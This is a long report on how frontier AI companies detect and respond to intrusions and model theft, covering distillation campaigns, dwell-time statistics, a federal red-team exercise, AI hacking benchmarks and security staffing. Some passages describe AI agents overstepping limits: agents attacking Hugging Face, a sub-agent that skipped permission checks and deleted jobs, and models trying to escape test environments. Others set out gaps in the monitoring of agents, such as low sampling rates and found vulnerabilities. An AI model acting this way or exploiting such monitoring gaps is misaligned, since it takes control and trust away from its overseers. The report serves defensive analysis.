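Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US government broadly supports the accusation. In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six developers, including the three from February. The agencies concluded that Moonshot had used answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

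A company can also respond differently than it would to weight theft, because the copying takes weeks or months and closing accounts stops it, at least until the copier opens new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This seems risky, since a legitimate customer who resembled a copier would get worse answers without knowing why. Fraud analysts and data scientists are best suited to this work, and a forensic examiner would have little to examine.

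### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table includes two cases described earlier, the exposed xAI key and the October intrusions at Fireworks.

| Case | What the intruder or insider reached | Who noticed | Time until discovery | Were weights involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of AI designs | Not public | Not public | No, according to people familiar with it |
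| Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and data centres | An outsider, after Google had closed its own inquiry | 19 months | Not in the charges |
| xAI key, 2025 | Ability to query at least 60 private models | An outside security firm | Not public; the key worked for two months after the first warning | No sign of copying |
| Distillation of Claude, reported February 2026 | More than 16 million exchanges | Anthropic | One campaign was still running | No |
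| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Allegedly, dozens of meetings | OpenAI | Two days for the device, up to a month for the recordings | No indication |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Sales, personnel and IT systems | Anthropic noticed part; Cathedral reported it | Not public | No, according to Anthropic |
| Fireworks, 2026 | Customers' secrets, datasets and unfinished models | Not public for the first intrusion | Not public | Yes, customers' unfinished models |

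Of these seven cases, the companies discovered two themselves and outsiders exposed two. Anthropic and Cathedral share credit for discovering one, and the public record does not establish who discovered the other two. Including the Hugging Face case, in which the company caught OpenAI's agents on its own, would bring the companies' total to three.

These numbers are too small to give a detection rate, and they are probably skewed. A company that finds a breach itself can often keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, while outsiders who find one may publish it. The sample may therefore understate how often companies detect intruders. But it also omits every intrusion that neither the company nor outsiders noticed, which biases it toward overstating detection.

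### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

By early December 2026, no leading AI company had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of its frontier model. The weights of Meta's LLaMA did spread across the internet in March 2023, but Meta had already given copies to approved researchers, so the leak did not require a break-in.

How much can be inferred from this silence depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a theft has happened at 20%. If 90% of thefts would have come to light by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2%. If only 30% would have, it should fall only to about 15%. The true share is unknown, but for thefts by a careful state it is probably closer to 30%, because the company would have to detect the copying and someone would then have to disclose it. Newspapers reported OpenAI's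 forum breach more than a year after it happened, and only because people spoke anonymously.

Company statements do not settle the question either. Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach the weights is firmer than OpenAI's October report of "no indications" of theft, but it covers only one intruder.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers, at least, do not have Claude's weights. A company that could run Claude on its own machines would have little reason to risk exposure by sending it 151 million requests through fraudulent accounts. This argument is weaker for an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model to itself, and for older models that the developers no longer wanted to copy.

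## How quickly intruders are found: investigation statistics and exercises

The few known incidents at AI companies can't show how long an intruder usually goes unnoticed. Breach investigation firms handle hundreds of cases a year, although few involve AI developers.

### Dwell time in recent investigations

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but far below the 146 days that SecurityWeek gives for 2015. Part of the long-term fall may reflect the growth of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and then announce themselves to demand payment.

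Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. Among ransomware victims, 44% heard from the attackers first. Someone who steals a model to use it in secret won't notify the victim, so cases disclosed by the attackers are little guide to weight theft. Excluding those cases, victims discovered about 60% of the intrusions and outsiders about 40%. The median time to discovery was 25 days when an outsider told the victim and nine days when the victim found the intruder, according to an article on longform.social.

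The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the gap between spies and criminals to their different aims. Criminals want immediate impact, while spies hide on devices that nobody monitors. Intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed hidden this way for an average of 393 days.

The overall median hardly reflects these slow cases. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions, 85 by criminals and 15 by spies. Victims discover the criminals at a steady rate over 20 days, and the spies after 122 days each. The median time to discovery is 12 days, and it would still be 12 days if the spies had all gone undiscovered for ten years.

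The espionage figure also excludes intrusions that were never discovered. Nobody knows what share go undiscovered, but if it were half, victims would discover only about a quarter of all espionage intrusions within 122 days.

The security company Sophos reports a much shorter median dwell time of three days (Al Bawaba's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026)). However, 84% of its 661 cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which are less likely than a frontier developer to attract a patient intelligence service. Sophos also attributes part of the recent fall to faster attackers. When an attack ends in an obvious way, such as locked files, a faster attacker shortens the dwell time even if the defenders have not improved.

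### Before or after the copy is complete?

Sophos (2025) found that, for three types of attack in which intruders took data, the median time from the start of the attack to the exfiltration was about 73 hours. Defenders detected the attack a median of 2.7 hours after that. Whether this is soon enough to protect a model depends on how fast data can leave the company's network. In 2.7 hours, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 1.2 terabytes, which is more than the whole one-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. A connection of 1 megabit per second can carry 1.2 gigabytes, or about 0.1% of the model.

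For each median (3, 14 and 122 days), the table shows how much of the model the intruder would have copied by the time the company found them. It assumes that copying starts on the day of entry and continues at the full permitted rate. The compressed copy is the 144-gigabyte version.

| Limit on outgoing data | Copy | Gone by day 3 | Gone by day 14 | Gone by day 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Full or compressed | All | All | All |
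| 1 megabit per second | Full | 3% | 15% | All |
| 1 megabit per second | Compressed | 23% | All | All |
| 50 gigabytes a month | Full | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| 50 gigabytes a month | Compressed | 3% | 16% | All |

When victims take the typical time to find a spy, only the tightest transfer limit prevents the spy from copying the whole model, and only if the spy can't compress it. Real intruders need time to reach the weights, which helps the defender a little. A spy who took a month to reach them and was found on day 122 would have 92 days for copying, almost exactly what the full model requires at 1 megabit per second. But half of the spies in Mandiant's cases went undetected for longer than 122 days.

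A frontier company could do better than these figures if it closely monitors the route out of the weights' environment, but it would need staff on duty outside business hours. Sophos found that 65% of data exfiltration took place during those hours, according to Al Bawaba.

### Five months inside a federal agency

In an exercise, unlike in an investigation, the people playing the intruder can report when they got in. In a 2023 exercise called SILENTSHIELD, CISA's red team, a group of specialists who imitate real attackers, broke into a large US federal agency without warning its security team. CISA published the results in 2024. The red team got in through a web server with a known, unfixed flaw, and separately through a fraudulent email. It took over the agency's whole Windows network, reached its most sensitive servers and then moved into a partner organisation.

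After five months the security team still did not appear to be investigating, so the red team told it about the intrusion. Without that, detection would have taken at least five months. The red team was also easier to detect than a real spy would be, because it left the system logs intact and, after reaching its first objectives, often imitated less skilled attackers to draw attention.

The agency had several chances to notice the intrusion. Its endpoint detection software quarantined some of the red team's tools, including the first one sent by email, but staff did not always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on other machines and never told the security team. The red team watched them searching and reinstalled its software elsewhere.

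On another occasion, a faulty tool sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. A thief who sent that much every day would need 125 days to copy a terabyte, and 18 days to copy the compressed model.

The agency's investigators also made mistakes that a trained forensic analyst should avoid. They trusted file dates that the red team had changed, and so misjudged when the breach began. A second set of dates on the same files would have revealed the change. They recorded network traffic on the compromised machines themselves, where the red team could watch the recording and could have altered it. Staff also discussed the investigation through compromised accounts.

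Other problems had little to do with skill. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, and it moved some important records into storage without analysing them. It had no procedure for taking a server offline to copy its disk without disrupting operations. The security team could not quickly change its detection rules because other teams controlled the tools. When analysts did write a rule to recognise one of the red team's programs, they found several similar copies but missed the six other kinds in use.

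This was a single agency in 2023, and a well-run AI company may do much better. To find out, it could ask a red team to steal a worthless file the size of its model, then measure how long its staff take to notice and cut the connection. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic was close to an unplanned test of this kind, but how long detection took is not public.

### How fast an AI attacker can work

AI may give defenders less time. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy. This is a simulated company network that AISI designed to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate areas for office work, administration and research, with automated protection on the machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The AI models being tested started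 without passwords and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, failed every time.

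At the median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out this attack 21 times in a row within Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days. RAND's weakest grade of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could pay for five runs at the median cost.

However, Zero Energy had no active defenders, human or AI, to respond to the alerts, so it does not measure detection. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). The models worked by testing guesses, which might set off many alarms on a real network.

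That helps only if someone responds to the alarms. At the federal agency, protective software was running but staff often left its alerts unread, conditions similar to those in Zero Energy. The safeguards may also not be an obstacle for long. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards.

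### AI systems as defenders

AI can also read alerts and logs faster than people can. In early tests, it has performed best at sorting alerts and answering specific questions, and much worse at finding an intruder without a lead.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave a model 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day period, of which 225 came from an attack. For each alert, the model could search the surrounding logs before dismissing the alert or passing it to a human. Across five common ways of organising its reasoning, the model wrongly dismissed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. It tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, and with one method it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records. Asking the model to review its own decisions made its results worse. One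 such review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79.

The researchers then divided the work among several copies of the model. One planned the search and committed to a verdict. Another, which couldn't see the first one's private reasoning, looked for evidence against that verdict. A third acted as judge, and either decided the case or sent it back for more evidence. The judge needed stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This arrangement missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). All six arrangements used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the improvement came from how the researchers organised the work.

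About 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts still went to humans. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would have to examine nearly 120 of them. At 20 minutes each, that would take 39 hours, or about five analysts, whereas examining all 10,000 would take more than 400 analysts. The test is weak evidence about spies, though, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scanning of websites and only two from an attempt to gain higher privileges. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) also reports that GPT-5 was almost perfect at recognising false alarms, but on only two sets, of 100 and 35 alerts.

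Models appear to investigate logs even better when they are given the right questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on 31 questions about two intrusions in a public training exercise. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, at about 31 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4%. But both earned about 50% without seeing any logs, which suggests that some of the answers were in their training data. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 are better evidence of skill, because they earned 92.1% and 88.4% with the logs and less than 20% without them. For most questions, the models also received the answers to earlier ones, which an investigator starting from nothing wouldn't have.

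Kassianik and colleagues argue that extra spending helps AI attackers more reliably than AI defenders, but their figures are mixed. When they let models spend more than $0.80 per task, Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on attack tasks and 2.6 on investigation, while GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 on attack and 6.9 on investigation.

Threat hunting is the most relevant test for a company worried about a quiet intruder, and models did very badly at it. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them, without hints, for the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of 11 models passed the test, which limited each hunt to 50 database queries.

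These scores probably understate what AI can contribute. A human hunter who finds one malicious event can open an investigation without listing all the others, and companies can run more than 50 queries. Opus 4.6 is also several generations behind Anthropic's current models. The benchmark comes from Simbian, which sells AI security tools and so benefits when models score poorly on their own. Simbian claims 95% accuracy when it adds its own software to the models (SecurityBrief), but that figure is not from the same test.

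Models also performed poorly on two parts of an investigation that matter for weight theft. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested both in the lab and scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The best of five scores for identifying exfiltration was 0.67. For identifying an intruder's movement between machines, four of the five scores were zero.

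The available scores for malware analysis are older. Models answered about 15% to 28% of the malware questions correctly in *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark by Meta and CrowdStrike, according to Cybersecurity News. SentinelOne argues in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* that multiple-choice questions leave out much of an analyst's job, such as finding the right logs and deciding when to escalate. Today's models are probably much better at the technical part. To break into Zero Energy, the Astra models had to study network protocols and operating system internals and build their own tools, as reverse engineers do.

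AI can therefore ease the shortage of people for first-line triage and reading large amounts of evidence, as it did for Hugging Face. It can also reduce the number of ways intruders can get in. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test version of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Companies still need experienced people to hunt for stealthy intruders, examine the alerts the AI passes on and check its conclusions.

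At the federal agency, an AI system could have read every alert the staff left unread, and might have caught the first malicious email on the day it arrived. It could not have recovered logs the agency had already deleted, and someone would still have had to approve taking a server offline.

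## How AI companies staff detection and response

A company still needs people to hunt for stealthy intruders and decide what to shut down, even if AI reads the alerts. In May 2025, Anthropic said that about 8% of its employees worked on security or closely related matters. That is more than the 5% RAND recommends at SL3, but the category is broad and may include people, such as engineers who design access controls, who have never investigated an intrusion.

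Google and Microsoft also sell security services, so they can call on specialists, such as Google's Mandiant investigators, whom a smaller company would have to hire. But specialists help only if they examine the right evidence, and Google's investigator closed the first inquiry into Linwei Ding without checking his earlier uploads. In 2025, xAI's security team responded to a warning about a working key by asking for a bug-bounty report, though one exchange is weak evidence about a team, especially more than a year later.

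### The jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise

Both companies combine detection engineering and incident response in one job. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* (online in January 2026) covers outside attacks and insider threats at every layer of the company's technology. The engineer writes detection rules, leads investigations and takes turns on call. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform Infrastructure* offered $320,000 to $405,000 for a related job working on the underlying software.

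OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Detection and Response*, online in August 2026, is more specific about AI infrastructure. OpenAI wants people who know how intruders attack the software that runs large clusters, can design detection that works across four cloud providers, and are comfortable thinking about risks in firmware and server management controllers. The job includes working out how to detect and stop AI agents that move across many systems at once.

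A threat intelligence analyst studies attackers and their methods so that colleagues know what to look for. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* role combines this with investigating customers who use the company's models for hacking. The two tasks overlap because the same attackers may both misuse the models and try to break into the company, but frequent customer misuse could leave little time to look for intruders who avoid notice. Anthropic hopes to automate some of its misuse investigations almost completely by January 2027, which might free staff for other work.

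Insider cases need both technical evidence and interviews. In OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, the engineer writes rules to detect abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, then supplies evidence to lawyers and human resources. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* to cover manufacturing and unreleased products. Anthropic's August 2026 advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator* covers sorting alerts, interviewing employees and monitoring outside threats against them.

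Of these job postings, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, online in September 2025, comes closest to describing a forensic analyst's job. Anthropic wanted someone to build its in-house hardware forensics, extract evidence from phones and computers, and document who had handled each item so that the evidence would hold up in court. The 2026 version omits this work. Anthropic may have already met the need or given the work to another team.

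The senior post is OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead*, which was advertised online in June 2026. The lead manages "several small teams" of senior engineers who handle logging, detection and response, and threat intelligence. OpenAI wants a security programme that can withstand the most capable attackers. That is ambitious for teams of this size, though OpenAI also expects them to make heavy use of its own models.

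| Job | Company and date online | Experience | Annual pay before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and response lead | OpenAI, June 2026 | At least 10 years in cybersecurity | $347,000–$490,000 |
| Detection and response engineer | Anthropic, January 2026 | 3 years in software engineering, or 5 in detection, response or threat hunting | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Insider-threat engineer | OpenAI, September 2026 | At least 5 years | $266,000–$385,000 |
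| Threat investigator | OpenAI, September 2026 | Background in threat intelligence, incident response or offensive security; no minimum | $230,000–$385,000 |
| Insider-risk investigator | Anthropic, August 2026 | 5 to 8 years, with 3 to 5 of interviewing | $245,000–$305,000 |
| Insider-risk investigator with device forensics | Anthropic, September 2025 | At least 8 years, with 5 of interviewing | $220,000–$275,000 |

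Anthropic's maximum salary for the forensics job was lower than its minimum salary for a detection engineer a few months later, even though the forensics job required more experience. Both companies seem to pay the most for people who can build automated detection.

### Skills missing from the advertisements

None of these jobs requires reverse engineering or memory forensics. Anthropic lists malware analysis and forensics as optional skills for its detection engineers, among several alternatives. OpenAI wants responders who can think about firmware risks. That helps in deciding what to monitor, but it is a very different skill from taking apart an unknown program, as FireEye's analysts did with Orion.

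The advertisements also don't mention tracing poisoned training data, testing a model for a backdoor or searching a room for hidden recorders. Some of this expertise clearly exists elsewhere in the companies. OpenAI had a specialist team search its conference room. In October 2026, Anthropic reported building a prototype that checks whether live responses come from a particular set of weights, much like the inference verification that Rinberg and colleagues proposed. Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic for the prototype, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

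Hardware security is becoming more urgent as companies build their own data centres. In the same October update, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms, which will require staff with expertise in both physical security and firmware. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

If a company's job advertisements don't mention a skill, that is weak evidence that it lacks a specialist. The company may already employ one, pay an outside firm, or prefer not to tell attackers what it lacks. An advertised skill is just as ambiguous, because a company that seeks someone to build its forensics capability may not have much of one yet. In May 2026, Anthropic was still advertising the detection and response job or had reposted it. That could mean the team was growing, the post was hard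 to fill, or Anthropic keeps the advertisement open.

### Who is awake at night?

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If an employee is available for 34 hours a week after holidays and training, the desk requires about five people. At Anthropic's advertised salaries for detection engineers, that costs $1.5 million to $2 million a year before equity and benefits.

A company can avoid most night shifts by hiring in several time zones. Anthropic has advertised detection and response jobs in four US cities, in London and, in March 2026, in Zürich. In winter, 5 p.m. in San Francisco is 2 a.m. in Zürich. If everyone worked from nine to five, nobody in these offices would be working for the next seven hours, which are 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. in Beijing. Anthropic's on-call rotation should cover this period, and the company may have responders elsewhere, but someone woken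 by a pager responds more slowly than someone already at work.

OpenAI has advertised its detection job in Sydney, Tokyo and Singapore, and its threat investigators work with teams in the United States and Britain. If the British teams include responders, staff in Singapore, London and San Francisco could hand over to one another and cover every hour of the working week in winter. Weekend cover would still depend on the rota, and the alert that eventually led OpenAI to stop its test agents arrived on a Sunday in July, at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco.

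### Grades and admissions

No published grade measures how well these teams would handle an intruder. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing, but has no separate grade for security. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta placed fourth, and xAI failed. A company could improve its grade by publishing more about its safety work, even if it hired no investigators.

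*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's essay, puts frontier companies broadly at RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders. That rating seems too high for Anthropic, which said in its February 2026 risk report that its protections were not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders". It defined these as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition includes many of the employees best placed to steal a model. The protections may still catch some of them, since a second employee has to approve access to the weights.

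State attackers are out of scope too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, notes that Anthropic thinks no frontier developer can yet stop them. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights, but the public version leaves out caveats to six of them without saying which. Keeping those details from attackers is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from judging the controls.

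Admissions like these deserve more trust than general claims of strong security, because a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own security, but they can still be incomplete. The office of US Representative Casar wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents it disclosed in July were the only ones, or what its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

Tests and incidents give better evidence. The blog describes a METR employee who spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In April, contractors at data-labelling suppliers used a flaw in another platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that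 Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. But Mythos Preview had been within the contractors' reach for about two weeks, so detection was slow even though the response was fast. A company that reports only the time from detection to containment will look much better than it should.

### Permanent staff, outside firms or cloud providers

A company that lacks a rare skill can hire for it, keep an outside firm on contract, or rely on the cloud provider that runs its machines.

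Permanent staff can respond fastest and know the most about AI systems. They know which training jobs are running, whose accounts start them and which strange results are software faults. The company has already vetted them and given them access, so they can begin within minutes and fewer people learn its secrets. Their cost is also modest compared with the value of a model. Two dozen detection engineers, the minimum team size RAND suggests for SL3, would cost $7 million to $10 million a year at Anthropic's advertised salaries, or about a tenth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

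The drawback of hiring specialists in-house is that some would have little to do in most weeks. A firmware analyst who sees one suspicious controller a year will lose practice and may leave. Suppose the analyst earns $400,000 a year and an outside expert charges $600 an hour. The salary would buy about 17 weeks of the expert's time, so hiring makes financial sense only if the company needs more than that each year. Hiring also makes sense if the company can't wait for an outside expert or doesn't want outsiders to see its systems.

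Outside firms investigate intrusions all the time, so they recognise attackers that a company's own staff may never have seen, as FireEye did in 2020. A large firm can also send dozens of people at once. When the suspect is on the security team, outsiders may be the only investigators the company can trust.

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike early in its response to the Hugging Face incident to help check what the agents had done on both companies' networks. This is a good use of an outside firm, because responders who have approved a shutdown or missed an alert aren't the best people to review their own actions.

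Outside investigators are slower to start if they have to sign a contract, pass vetting and learn how a training cluster works during an emergency. Using them also means that more people see valuable research. A company can reduce these problems by vetting named investigators in advance, giving them accounts that stay disabled until needed, and including them in exercises. If the contract guarantees only that the investigators will be qualified, without naming them, the company may spend the first day explaining its systems.

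Cloud providers have the best view of the lower levels of the machine because they control the hardware, the firmware and the software that divides each server among customers. They can also notice an attack that affects several customers at once. In the Storm-0558 case, for example, Microsoft found nearly all the victims. A provider also spreads the cost of round-the-clock staff and hardware specialists over all its customers, so even a small AI company gets some benefit from these experts.

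The same case shows the danger of relying on the provider, since the intruders used Microsoft's own signing key. A provider also can't easily tell a thief's computing job from a researcher's if both run under a valid account. Some providers develop competing models, so giving their investigators wide access is awkward.

Most frontier companies use more than one cloud, which adds to the work of detection and response. Anthropic serves its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and has advertised for a team leader to protect weights and customer data across several clouds. If an intruder moved from one provider to another, each provider would see only its own part of the attack, and Anthropic's staff would have to combine the evidence. When the company runs machines in its own data centre, no cloud provider sees even part of an attack on them.

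Detection, triage, containment and the first look at suspicious code should stay within the AI company, because they depend on speed and knowledge of its systems. Deeper reverse engineering can go to an outside firm. Cloud providers should supply evidence from the hardware they control, under a contract that specifies which logs they keep, for how long, and how quickly they must hand them over.

### Hiring and vetting without a state's powers

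Many people who know how intelligence services attack have worked for one. OpenAI wants its detection lead to hold a Top Secret clearance or be willing and eligible to get one. Anthropic counts government and counterintelligence experience as an advantage for insider-risk investigators, but also asks for at least a year or two in the private sector.

The companies probably pay far more than most government jobs of this kind, so they can attract these people, but this takes staff from the agencies that would help the companies in an emergency. Hiring former officials also doesn't give a company their old access to classified information. A former official may recognise a state's methods but be unable to tell uncleared colleagues how they know. An agency can still send warnings to cleared staff, which is a good reason for OpenAI's requirement.

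Vetting is harder for companies than for states because companies have less access to records. OpenAI's job advertisements promise to consider qualified applicants with arrest or conviction records, as California state and local laws require. These laws protect people from unfair exclusion, and a criminal record would be a poor guide to espionage anyway, because a foreign intelligence service would normally choose someone without one. Companies therefore have to rely more on limiting access and watching for unusual behaviour after hiring.

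Insider-risk programmes do this work, and OpenAI's is several years old. An early job advertisement for an insider-risk investigator at OpenAI linked the role to a commitment the company had made to the White House. But a programme that covers only employees leaves out many people with access. The blog on Anthropic's August report describes about 50,000 workers at outside suppliers who had been vetted only by those suppliers. For nearly a year, until April 2026, they used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that removed the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

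### Watching the researchers

Researchers need freedom to experiment, and much of what they do would look suspicious in an ordinary business. They copy large files, start thousands of short jobs and run code that an AI has just written. OpenAI asks its insider-threat engineers to balance preventive controls against the friction those controls cause. This is sensible, because people often get around rules they find unworkable.

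Exceptions to monitoring can also cause problems, even when made for good reasons. In February 2026, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code changes and commands that Anthropic's coding agents produced for more than 90% of staff. A small minority had opted out, some because they worked with users' private data. According to the blog, the August report describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

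Even the monitored activity gets limited attention. By August, Anthropic was checking 25% of the significant actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model used tools. If the system picks requests independently, it would have an 18% chance of checking at least one of 100 such requests. After automatic filtering, researchers who specialise in controlling AI read about 50 cases a week. These monitors are designed to detect misbehaving models. The security team runs separate monitors for intruders and dishonest employees, but both could miss an intruder who uses a company's own agents.

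By January 2027, Anthropic wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development and AI searching them for worrying behaviour by people and models. The records would greatly help investigators, but they would also show in detail what every researcher does. A careless or hostile manager could use them to find people who had raised safety concerns with a regulator. Anthropic could reduce that risk by logging every search of the records and having someone outside the security team review the log.

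Stronger isolation also slows researchers down. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built trial versions to measure the slowdown and planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. This is progress, but running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research there.

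### Authority to stop a training run

Security staff can't contain much if research always takes priority. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, directed by the security team from early April, that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work. Among other changes, Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the model weights.

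This shows that leadership supported the security team over several months, but not whether the engineer on call could stop a training run at night. The April effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where Anthropic's July incidents happened. Anthropic then paused some tests and higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning, and a few of those parts were still paused at the end of August.

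Anthropic has automated the decision to intervene in one narrow kind of emergency. If a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Automation helps because people worry about annoying senior researchers and get used to alarms. In a separate review of its training tasks, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false, which kept flawed tasks in use too long.

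OpenAI is writing rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart. Different people should probably hold these two powers. Any responder on duty should be able to pause a run without asking permission, while a restart should need approval from both the security and research teams. If a run costs $1 million a day, pausing it by mistake for two hours wastes about $83,000, and engineers can resume from the last checkpoint. In the same two hours, a thief with a fast connection could copy most of a one-trillion-parameter model.

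## Government incident-response practice and reporting duties

After the July intrusion, OpenAI began writing rules on who may pause work and who may approve a restart. Under government guidance, an organisation should settle this before an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that every response policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down systems. This guidance is voluntary for private companies and was written mostly with ordinary networks in mind, but much of it suits a frontier developer.

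### What the guidance prescribes

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases carried out by a separate team. Incidents were fairly rare then, and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guide, by Nelson and colleagues, spreads the work across the whole organisation and recommends that staff share lessons as soon as they learn them. It omits detailed instructions because they go out of date too quickly, and refers readers to the US cybersecurity agency's playbooks for examples.

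CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) give those instructions to civilian federal agencies. An agency uses the incident playbook when it has confirmed malicious activity and either has declared a major incident or can't yet reasonably rule one out. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to respond, as it is under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule.

Preparation takes up much of the playbook. Agencies record what normal activity looks like, test their containment plans, and run the security team's systems separately from the rest of the network so that an intruder can't stop the defenders from seeing what is happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more weight on practice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*, the centre's July 2026 guidance recommends rehearsing real shutdowns, restarts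 and rebuilds. The NCSC's technical chief for the economy compares having a written plan without practice to reading about a marathon. A frontier company could cut a cluster's outgoing traffic during a training run and time the recovery, so that its responders know how long a pause would set the run back.

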